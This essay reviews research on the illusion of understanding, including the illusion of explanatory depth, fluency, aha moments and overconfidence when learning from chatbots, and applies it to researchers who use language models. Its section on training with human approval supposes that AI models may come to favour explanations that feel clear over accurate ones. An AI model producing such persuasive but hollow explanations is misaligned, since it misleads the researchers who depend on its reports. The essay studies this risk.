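# AI research tools and the feeling of insight without understanding

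## What is the difference between understanding and feeling that one understands?

A person has insight without understanding when something has come to seem clear to them, but they could not predict how it will behave, change it on purpose, or explain it under questioning. Philosophers and psychologists described this state long before AI systems could cause it. It matters more in practice now because so many researchers work with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a large neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict how a text continues. It can answer questions, write code and draft proofs in fluent prose. A researcher who works with one may well judge that the project has moved forward. That judgement is felt progress, whereas actual progress is an advance that holds up when someone tests it independently of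 the judgement.

Suppose a researcher is training a neural network. For four days the loss, a number that measures the network's errors, falls as expected. On the fifth day it jumps and stays high. She gives the logs to a language model, which returns a one-page explanation. According to the explanation, the network received a stretch of corrupted data while the learning rate, which sets how large a correction the network makes at each step, was near its peak. The corrections grew too large, and the network lost much of what it had learned. The explanation is well organised and fits the graph of the loss, and she feels that she understands what happened.

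If she understands what went wrong, she can keep the fault out of the next run. She can look at the plans for other runs and say which is in danger and roughly when. She can also answer hypothetical questions, such as whether the run would have survived if the bad data had come a week later, when the learning rate was lower. Or she may be unable to do any of this and only feel that the pieces fit. That afternoon she can't easily tell which is the case, because a wrong explanation could have felt just as good.

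### Understanding as an ability

This distinction follows the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability based on knowing what depends on what. Someone who understands a thing can draw correct inferences about it, many of them about what would happen if something were different. Ylikoski takes from Wittgenstein the idea that understanding is not an experience or mental event.

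People can show this ability through control, which means intervening and getting the result they intended. The more kinds of failure they can repair, the better they understand the thing. Prediction also counts, since nobody can intervene in the past or in a distant star, and it counts for more when the predictions are precise and cover a broad range of circumstances. Scientists must also be able to state the principles at work, whereas a mechanic may repair an engine without being able to say how. Ylikoski therefore adds explanation, and measures it by how many different questions a person can answer about why something happened and what would have changed it.

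Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a person can understand some parts of a thing but not others. One person knows a computer's software, another knows its circuits, and most people know only which buttons to press. So asking whether the researcher understands her failed run is a little crude, because she might understand why the loss jumped and have no idea why it failed to recover.

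She might also understand the language model's account of the run without understanding the run itself. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, distinguish understanding a phenomenon from understanding the theory or model that scientists use to represent it. The researcher could show that she understands the account well by restating it, drawing out its implications and defending it to a colleague, but whether she understands the run depends on what happens in the next one.

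### The sense of understanding

The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something. Ylikoski counts it among what psychologists call feelings of knowing, the signals people use to keep track of the state of their own minds. It gives people the confidence to act, and they can take its absence as a reason to hold off. It is also pleasant, which helps keep them curious, and they use it to judge when they know enough to stop looking.

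The feeling of understanding can mislead, since people sometimes feel that they understand something when they don't, and sometimes understand it without feeling anything in particular. The feeling also tends to arrive all at once ("now I get it"), though understanding itself is an ability that grows gradually. Ylikoski's main evidence for the gap between the two comes from experiments in which people rated how well they understood everyday devices and then had to explain them.

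### Trout's case against the feeling

People accept an explanation when it feels right, but the philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that this feeling is no guide to whether the explanation is good. Trout points to Ptolemy, who was sure that the earth sat at the centre of the universe, and Galen, who was sure that black bile caused melancholy. Both were wrong. Knowledge can also come with no feeling of insight. In one line of experiments, people spent days listening to words in several voices and learned the voices without knowing it. They later identified words faster, and with fewer errors, when they heard them in the same voices.

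Trout attributes much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been, and after three to six months 84 percent of them showed this effect. Explanations also come after the event, and once someone has traced an outcome to its causes, the outcome seems almost inevitable.

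The other bias is overconfidence, a failure of calibration, which is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days will see rain on about seventy of them. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death and had them state the odds that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99 percent confidence, they were right 73 percent of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85 to 90 percent of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers show the same bias within their own subjects. Trout grants that strict and repeated feedback can cure it, but points out that scientists rarely get such feedback.

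Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is a valid cue only when the theory behind it is already accurate, and in those cases the feeling seems to add nothing. Copernicus, for example, wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives to a sun-centred system, but this reaction was not evidence for the system, even though he was right to put the sun at the centre.

Parts of this argument do not fully support its conclusion. Ylikoski agrees that the feeling misleads, but objects that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations and relies on a general overconfidence bias whose measurement other psychologists had criticised. Trout also holds that the feeling would deserve some trust only if it correlated at least somewhat with accuracy, and denies that it does. Yet in the causes-of-death study, the people who were surer were right more often, although their calibration was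 terrible. Trout asserts that people have historically had more false experiences of understanding than genuine ones, but gives only examples, not a count. It is safer to conclude that the feeling is a poor measure of how likely an explanation is to be right than to conclude that it is worthless.

### De Regt's reply and what remains in dispute

De Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, responded to Trout's challenge by defending understanding as something that matters to knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts, de Regt held that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding. De Regt therefore accepted nearly everything Trout said about the feeling, but denied that it undermines understanding itself.

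De Regt treats understanding as a skill. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, explains the later version of this view with the example of an aeroplane. Someone may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of moving air to its pressure, and the facts about the wing, but still lack the ability to construct an explanation of why the plane stays up from what they know. Constructing one requires a theory that scientists find intelligible. De Regt counts a theory as intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

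Trout replied in 2005 that de Regt had misread the original argument, which criticized only counterfeit understanding. Newman quotes Trout's conditions for genuine understanding: the belief must be at least approximately true, the person must have enough related theoretical knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief.

The two sides agree that a feeling doesn't amount to understanding, but they disagree about what understanding requires. Trout holds that a badly false explanation gives no understanding. De Regt (2015) holds that the crucial condition is an intelligible theory rather than a true one, partly because scientists get so much use out of idealised models they know to be false. If the researcher's page named the wrong cause but still let her predict the next failure, Trout would say she had understood nothing about the cause, while de Regt could allow that she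 had understood something about the run.

Newman rejects both accounts. A student who memorises the law of refraction, some facts about raindrops and the conclusion that a rainbow appears could meet Trout's conditions and still not see why the rainbow follows. A person can also follow an explanation of lift but be unable to derive anything from it, which would fail de Regt's test. The first objection seems stronger, and it applies directly to anyone who reads machine-written explanations. The second mainly shows that understanding comes in degrees, as Ylikoski had already said.

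Philosophers also disagree about whether the feeling of understanding has any value as evidence. According to de Regt and colleagues, Peter Lipton and Stephen Grimm think it does, while de Regt and Ylikoski think it has none, and Ylikoski considers it harmful to research in several ways. On any of these views, the researcher would still need to test her explanation on another run.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

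The feeling's effect on an inquiry may matter more than whether it counts as evidence. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people treat the sense of understanding, which Nguyen calls a feeling of clarity, as a signal that they have thought enough and can safely turn to something else, while they treat confusion as a signal to keep going.

People have limited time, so they need a feeling of understanding to signal when they can stop investigating. Most practical questions have no point at which someone can be certain of having finished, and other questions are always waiting. The feeling has to be fallible, because making sure that one fully understands a matter would take the exhaustive investigation that the feeling exists to spare people.

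Anything that produces the feeling of understanding without the understanding will therefore end the inquiry too early, before the person reaches the flaws. According to Nguyen, an imitation has to reproduce what understanding feels like, but only until the person stops looking. Coming to understand something feels like unconnected facts fitting together, and having understood it feels like ease in sorting new cases, producing explanations and passing them on to others. An imitation also has an advantage over an honest account, which must fit even the awkward facts, because it can be inaccurate wherever that makes it more satisfying.

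Conspiracy theories are one of Nguyen's two main cases, and some of them have authors who mean to manipulate. The other case, a university's system for reporting test scores, doesn't require anyone to have that intent. Teachers enter scores under standard headings, and the scores pass up through the department and the college until they support the claim that the university is living up to its core values. The system's designers wanted to run a large institution fairly, but the numbers are so easy to use, and connect so neatly, that staff may stop asking whether they measure education. Nguyen adds that if a system survives and spreads because of this appeal, the appeal has become part of its function, whatever its designers intended.

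Nguyen offers this as a supposition that would explain a good deal, and calls for more empirical work on it. The supposition concerns everyday decisions, and a footnote allows that for the long projects of science, Trout may be right to ignore the feeling and look at predictions and tests. But much of a scientist's day consists of everyday decisions. A researcher deciding whether to look further into a failed run, when a proper test would tie up expensive machines for days, is in the position Nguyen describes. Although the three agree on little else, Ylikoski also holds that the sense of understanding leads people to stop inquiring, and Trout suspects that the settled feeling of overconfidence prompts them to stop considering other explanations.

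### Training on approval, and alignment research

Nguyen wrote before chatbots were widely used, but the point about intent applies to how companies make them. A network that has only learned to continue text is an awkward assistant, so developers train it further on human approval. In the standard method, people choose the answer they prefer from each pair, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

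Training language models on people's approval did much to make them useful, and people often prefer the better answer because it is better. But someone who has a few minutes to read each of two explanations of an unfamiliar subject has to judge partly by which seems clearer. Training then reinforces whatever won the comparison, so it could favour features that make readers feel they understand, whether or not they do, though nobody involved meant to mislead anyone.

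That does more harm the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Nguyen contrasts bridge-building, where a bad theory leads to bridges that fall down, with subjects in which no obvious failure reveals the error. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people mean them to do, has questions of both kinds. Researchers can find out fairly quickly whether a new training method makes a model refuse more of a fixed set of dangerous requests. It is much harder to check whether the same model would behave well in a situation that nobody knows how to stage, and a researcher may have to act on an explanation of the model's behaviour long before any failure could show that the explanation is wrong.

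## Why can an explanation feel complete when it is not?

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the experiments with everyday devices that Ylikoski relies on. They found that people tend to think they can explain how something works in more depth than they can, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

### Rozenblit and Keil's experiments

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, they looked at pictures illustrating low, medium and high levels of understanding of a crossbow. They then rated how well they understood a list of other things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a version in which the list had 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and participants then explained four of them.

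Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated an earlier procedure with 83 students. The students rated how well they understood an item, then wrote a step-by-step explanation showing how each step caused the next. They then rated again how well they had understood the item at the start. Next, they were asked a diagnostic question that nobody could answer without knowing the critical part of the mechanism, such as how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber, and gave another rating. After reading a short expert explanation, they rated what they had known before reading it and, finally, how well they now understood the item.

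Participants' ratings of their original knowledge dropped sharply over these stages, and many were shocked at how little they knew. A lower rating shows only that people changed their minds about how much they knew, so their written explanations matter too. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that people trying to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct components.

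Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, such as national capitals, the plots of films and how to cook pasta. The illusion was absent for procedures, and much smaller for facts and stories than for mechanisms. Ordinary overconfidence should inflate all these ratings, so Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion had a cause particular to explanation. For this reason, Ylikoski thinks the objections to Trout's argument from general overconfidence do not apply to their evidence.

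### Why mechanisms might be special

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four possible causes. One is that people may confuse what they know with what they can see by looking at the object. Someone explaining how a bicycle in front of them works can see the chain running from the pedals to the back wheel, and may not notice how much of their explanation depends on seeing it.

People may also confuse one level of explanation with another. A car has brakes, the brakes have lines and pads, and these have parts of their own. Someone who grasps what the brakes do feels a rush of insight and may assume they also understand the levels below.

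Explanations also have no obvious end point. Someone who wonders how a lock works has little idea what a full answer would contain, so they can't easily test themselves, as they could by trying to name the capital of Peru. Finally, people rarely explain things, so they have few past failures to learn from.

All of this applies to the researcher with the failed training run. She has the language model's explanation open in front of her and can follow its main points. She doesn't know what a complete explanation would include, and she hasn't yet had to explain the failure herself.

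People may simply misread the question. *How does this work?* can be a request for instructions. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, who wants to know what to press and doesn't care about short-range radio waves. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of zippers highly may be rating their knowledge of what a zipper does rather than how it works.

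Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this by telling some students to rate their knowledge of how each device physically works. With these instructions, the illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. The researchers also expected students to explain a device better after comparing it with similar ones, but the explanations stayed shallow, and the gap between the students' first and later ratings grew.

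People judge their own understanding more accurately when they know exactly what they are judging, and the original instructions probably exaggerated the illusion. But outside a laboratory, nobody asks the question that carefully. A researcher who asks herself whether she understands a result can easily answer a simpler question instead, such as whether she could use it.

### What the drop in ratings measures

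On the usual reading of these experiments, trying to explain a zipper makes people notice gaps in what they know about zippers, but it should not change how well they think they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in three preregistered experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Participants rated how well they understood six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. The first two experiments used only mechanical devices, while the third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

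| Experiment | Items rated | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item participants explained | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| 1 | The five they did not explain | 3.99 | 3.45 |
| 2 | The item participants explained | 3.47 | 3.11 |
| 2 | The five they did not explain | 3.47 | 3.03 |
| 2 | All six, in the group that copied a text | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| 3 | The item participants explained | 4.07 | 3.86 |
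| 3 | The five they did not explain | 4.01 | 3.59 |
| 3 | All six, in the group that copied a text | 4.10 | 3.95 |

These drops are small on a seven-point scale, and people lowered their ratings of things they hadn't explained at least as much as their ratings of the thing they had. Ratings also dropped after people copied out a text. In the second experiment, that drop was about half as large as the drop for the explained item, so a good part of the effect may come from asking the same question twice.

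The evidence that explaining a thing lowers people's confidence about that thing in particular is fairly weak. In the second experiment, the difference from the control group was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test. In the third, ratings of the explained item fell by 0.21 points, compared with 0.15 in the control group. People who explained how a speedometer works even rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterward, and their understanding of everything else lower. The groups also ended up unequal in size, and Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests more people dropped out when they had to write an explanation.

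Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may have a separate illusion of understanding for each thing, and failing to explain one may make them doubt that they understand the rest. Or the illusion may be general overconfidence, which a single failure is enough to reduce. The experiments could not distinguish between them because they did not include a type of knowledge that is supposed to be immune to the illusion.

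*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found no illusion of understanding for common procedures, which matches Rozenblit and Keil's result, but did find one for the plots of familiar films. The illusion disappeared when the list mixed procedures with other items, which suggests that it depends heavily on the setting.

The thesis also used ChatGPT to score the quality of the explanations. The more a participant had overrated their explanation, the further their rating fell, but only for the item they had explained. The thesis therefore proposes that a failed explanation shows people gaps in their knowledge of that item and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

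Wilson objected that Meyers and colleagues had participants re-rate everything on one page, which encourages them to compare the items. But in Wilson's own experiment, participants explained six of twelve devices, and ratings again fell further for the unexplained ones. In a second experiment, part of the effect remained a week later, even for devices participants had not seen before.

Wilson also raises the possibility of regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating by mistake will tend to give a more typical one the next time. But on its own, this would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it can't explain why the average falls.

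Even so, the illusion persists. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. They had expected feeling powerful to strengthen it, but this made little difference. It is unclear what the drop in ratings measures, because it combines a discovery about one item with a general loss of confidence and the effect of being asked again. Comparing someone's rating with the quality of what they can explain is a better way to measure how far they overrate their understanding of a particular thing.

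### Knowledge within reach

People may also overrate their understanding because they confuse what they know with what others know. Almost everyone knows that humans need oxygen, but few can say why, and the rest may still feel that they know. Wilson describes experiments by Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016), who gave people descriptions of made-up phenomena. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the knowledge was easy to get. There was nothing more to know about these phenomena, so the extra understanding can't have been real.

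In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some participants look up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others got the same information without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without looking anything up. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when the experimenters had filtered the results so that the search found nothing relevant.

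These ratings show that searching raises confidence, but not that the higher confidence is mistaken. *People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (Ward, 2021) comes closer to showing that it is mistaken. People who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became too optimistic about how much they would know without it.

Emmaline Drew Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh (2023) replicated the main finding in several experiments, reported in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, and the pictures on web pages were not the reason. The effect is reasonably secure, but it is less clear that people are mistaking the internet's knowledge for their own. A successful search might just put them in a confident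 mood. Psychologists have since asked similar questions about people who learn from chatbots.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

The explanations discussed so far have mostly been people's own. People can overrate someone else's explanation for a further reason: it is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people use it as a cue to whether a claim is true.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the background and others in colours that were harder to read. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easier-to-read statements true, though legibility has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

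Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and its effect is better established. Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled several decades of experiments in *The Truth About the Truth* and found that people believe repeated statements more than new ones, with a moderate effect size. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in false statements that contradicted what participants already knew.

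Other claims about fluency have less support. One well-known experiment suggested that people reason more carefully when a problem is in a hard-to-read typeface. Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled many attempts to repeat it and found no benefit, so a confusing layout will not reliably protect a reader from a bad argument.

Fluency can be a reasonable cue to truth. People come across true statements more often than any particular false one, so what feels familiar is often true. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach (2007) trained people in a setting where the easy statements were usually false, and they began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. This suggests that ease is useful only to the extent that it tracks truth in a given setting. If a language model writes its correct and incorrect explanations in equally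 smooth prose, ease of reading can't help anyone tell them apart.

Most of this evidence concerns single statements that people judge in a few seconds. An explanation is longer, and readers could stop to check it. Still, *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) notes that learners often misjudge how well they understood an explanation they have just received, which can keep them from engaging with it further. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes such overestimates as closer to the rule than the exception, and suggests that people who can follow what happens in a physics video assume they have also grasped the underlying mechanism.

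Details that explain nothing can also make an explanation more satisfying. For *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues wrote good and bad explanations of psychological findings and added an irrelevant remark about the brain to some of each kind. The bad explanations merely restated the finding. Laypeople and students on a neuroscience course found them more satisfying with the remark, but neuroscience experts did not. Keil later cited this as a case where people feel a rush of insight without understanding any more than before.

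### Insight that spills over, and insight that is right

The feeling can also come as a sudden "aha" rather than a general sense of ease. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether an aha about one thing could make people believe something else. They showed 300 people true and false claims with one word scrambled, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", and asked them to solve the anagram and then judge whether the claim was true.

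People rated claims as truer when they had solved an anagram in them, including claims that were false. The effect was strongest when they reported an aha moment, with a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Unscrambling "lithium" in a claim about the metal's weight provides no evidence for the claim, but people seem to have mistaken their insight about the word for insight about the claim.

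Participants in this experiment had a correct insight about the word, but they treated it as support for a claim that happened to appear nearby. The researcher with the failed run could make a similar mistake. She might suddenly see how the learning rate and the corrupted data fit together in the model's account. That would be a real insight into the account, but she might then take it as a reason to believe that this is what happened in the run.

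However, there is good evidence that insights people reach by themselves are often correct. Carola Salvi and colleagues (2016), in *Insight Solutions Are Correct More Often Than Analytic Solutions*, gave people several kinds of puzzle and asked how they had reached each answer. Answers that came in a flash of insight were right more often than answers worked out step by step. Laukkonen and colleagues (2021), in *Getting a Grip on Insight*, had people squeeze a handheld device when they felt an aha moment, and stronger squeezes tended to accompany correct solutions.

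The two findings are compatible, and the type of problem probably explains much of the difference. In one common puzzle, people look for a word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce". Someone who thinks of "apple" can quickly check it against all three, so wrong answers rarely produce an aha. People who work step by step are also more likely to guess when time is running out, which lowers their score. Most explanations in research can't be checked this quickly. The aha then comes from how well the parts fit together, which they can do even when the explanation is wrong.

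The puzzle results therefore count against Trout, as the causes-of-death study did, though how far they carry over to research is uncertain.

### Are scientists exposed too?

Ylikoski argues that scientists make these errors too, even though they spend their working lives looking for flaws in explanations. The argument is that scientists use the same mental machinery as everyone else, and that most of what sets them apart, such as their instruments and standards of evidence, has little to do with judging explanations.

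This part of Ylikoski's case has the most direct experimental support. *Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have reported the illusion in experts as well as novices. One such report, Fisher and Keil's *The Curse of Expertise* (2016), studied graduates. The more educated participants judged their understanding of everyday topics accurately but overrated their understanding of topics from the subject they had studied at college, apparently because they hadn't noticed how much detail they had forgotten. Working scientists who use the material every day may forget less of it, though.

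Keil summarises psychologists' observations, many by Kevin Dunbar, of how scientists reason in laboratories. The scientists' theories were more refined than a layperson's, but they had gaps too. The scientists used rough sketches where they lacked details, and relied on hunches and loose analogies. They still made major discoveries during the observations, so shallow understanding by itself evidently doesn't stop science from working. The observations don't show how far the scientists overestimated what they knew.

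Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s had to work out which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but the verbal reason he gave for it would have produced wrong answers in slightly different versions of the problem. His explanation failed by Ylikoski's standard because it did not correctly show what would happen if things were different.

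Even statistics that researchers use routinely can lead to explanations that feel complete but are wrong. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones, both in Quebec and in the other provinces. Yet across Canada as a whole, English-speaking families had more. The reversal happens because families of both kinds were smaller in Quebec, where 85 percent of the French-speaking families lived but only 6 percent of the English-speaking ones did. Someone who saw only the national figures could invent a satisfying cultural explanation for a difference that runs the other way in both parts of the country.

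These cases and arguments don't show how common the error is. *The Flatland Fallacy* similarly suggests that psychologists settle for explanations that are too simple, partly because simple explanations feel like understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether an incomplete explanation implies an illusion. Every causal explanation leaves something out, and a scientist who treats hers as provisional has no illusion about it. Heck is right that incompleteness is not enough. The scientist must think her explanation is better than it is, and establishing that requires measuring both how good she thinks it is and how good it actually is.

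Ylikoski gives further reasons to think that scientists are in a worse position than Rozenblit and Keil's participants. Those participants could compare their account of a lock with an expert's, but scientists at the edge of their field have no correct answer to compare theirs with, and may not agree on what a correct explanation would look like. The claim is hard to test directly because experimenters can't score the scientists' explanations without a known answer.

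Journals do little to help, since they give authors detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations. Explanations tend to go in the discussion section, where editors often let them stay vague. Students likewise learn to explain things by imitation, without formal instruction. Ylikoski offers this as an observation about scientific life and does not measure its effect on anyone's confidence.

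Ylikoski makes a related, better-supported suggestion that scientists may confuse how much a hypothesis would explain with how much evidence there is for it. Psychologists have found that people consider an event more probable once they have a story that explains it. Ylikoski suspects the reverse also happens, and that someone who is already sure a hypothesis is true feels that it explains more than it does, but this remains a conjecture.

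The last difficulty Ylikoski raises is the division of labour in science. A scientist relies on colleagues whose work she is not competent to judge, and she cannot tell from her own sense of understanding what they understand. She has to go by their reputation or their word, and they have reasons to sound impressive. Keil is less worried by this dependence. He notes that most people who use brain scanners to study thinking have only a modest grasp of how the signals are processed, but he thinks science succeeds because researchers know when to defer and to whom. Sloman and Rabb's experiments with made-up phenomena come closest to testing Ylikoski's worry. They show that people feel they understand a phenomenon better when they believe that scientists understand it, but they did not examine how scientists judge what their own field understands.

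## Do people who learn from a chatbot overrate what they know?

People who search the internet for explanations become more confident in what they can explain. A chatbot might inflate their confidence more than a search engine does, because it gives them a finished explanation. Some experiments support this and others don't, partly because researchers have measured three different things: how far people trust the model's answers, how much they think they know themselves, and what they can do without the model after using it.

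Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The researcher with the failed training run might be right to trust the language model's explanation, but wrong to think she could now diagnose a similar failure herself. Or she might realise she has learned very little and not mind, because she can ask the model again next time.

### Confidence in the model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's trust in a language model's answers with the accuracy of those answers. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, covered academic and professional subjects, and were answered by older models from OpenAI and Google. The rest were trivia questions answered by a small version of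 OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most participants were not experts in the academic subjects, so they had to judge those answers largely by the accompanying explanations.

The researchers also measured how confident the model was. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, including each possible answer to a question. Users don't normally see these probabilities, but the researchers compared them with the participants' estimates.

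The researchers first measured calibration. They grouped the answers by stated confidence, found the difference between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If people are 90 percent confident in a group of answers and only 60 percent are correct, that group has an error of 30 percentage points. People's estimates had a much larger average error than the models' own probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

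The other measure was how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' probabilities scored about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia, while people reading the models' explanations scored about 0.6 on both. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the readers.

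Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations. For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their separation score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons given. Irrelevant remarks about the brain had a similar effect on laypeople in the experiment by Weisberg and colleagues.

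People trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of models always wording their answers to match their internal probabilities, Steyvers and colleagues looked only at responses where the two happened to match. In these cases, participants' confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but usually didn't know enough to replace it. When participants overrode the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

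These experiments don't show how large the overconfidence typically is. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. Trusting a model is a bigger mistake on questions like these than on the ones people usually ask, and models have improved a lot since then. The effect of length is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how people read.

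### Confidence in answers reached with a model

People more often use a chatbot to produce work of their own, which they then have to judge. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT open beside the problems and had to send it at least one message about each. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved.

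People using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3,543 people worked on the same problems without AI and averaged 9.45. ChatGPT therefore seemed to help people considerably, but in the newer study's statistical model, their bias towards overestimation was about twice as large as in the earlier sample.

But the two samples came from different studies, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study that included a group working without AI. They told all participants that accurate estimates would earn a bonus.

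| Study | Group | Problems solved (of 20) | Participants' estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| 2 | With ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| 2 | Without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People who worked without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people who used ChatGPT. The two groups were also equally poor at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones, with separation scores of 0.62 and 0.61. In this fairer comparison, ChatGPT raised both people's scores and their estimates by about three and a half problems.

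ChatGPT changed who was overconfident. Without AI, the people who did worst overestimated their scores far more than the people who did best, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, most people got similar scores and this difference shrank. Fernandes and colleagues conclude from their statistical model that the effect disappeared, leaving a shared tendency to overestimate scores.

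Much of the overestimate may have been misplaced trust in ChatGPT. In the first study, participants guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. By the researchers' count, 145 of the 246 participants relied on it heavily, copying in the questions without examining the answers. Someone who works this way and thinks ChatGPT gets 18 right will expect a high score, whatever she thinks of her own reasoning. Participants also thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI, only about two more than the people in the earlier study had managed.

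Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. It also depends on self-ratings, and someone who overrates her reasoning may overrate her knowledge of AI too, which would produce the correlation even if knowing about AI had no effect. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* describes how Monash University researchers tested students' skill with these tools directly and found that the students overestimated it. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that knowing about AI makes people worse judges of their work, though it gives no sign that this knowledge helps.

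### Confidence in one's own knowledge

Participants in these experiments judged answers that a model had helped produce. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, instead asked whether learning from a chatbot strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth. They gave 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work, and used ChatGPT to prepare a detailed explanation for each question. One group asked a customised ChatGPT the questions and received the prepared explanations. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing their source, and a control group received no explanations.

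The students rated how good an explanation they could give on a seven-point scale, then wrote their explanations and rated them. The drop in ratings was largest in the chatbot group. It was 0.54 points larger than among students who read the same texts and 0.90 points larger than in the control group.

People who learn from a chatbot usually get different information from people who learn in other ways, and in smoother prose. In this experiment both groups got the same words, so neither the content nor the style can explain the difference. It must come from something about asking a chatbot and receiving its reply. The experiment can't narrow this down further, because only the chatbot group asked a question, saw the answer arrive in a conversation and knew that an AI had supplied it.

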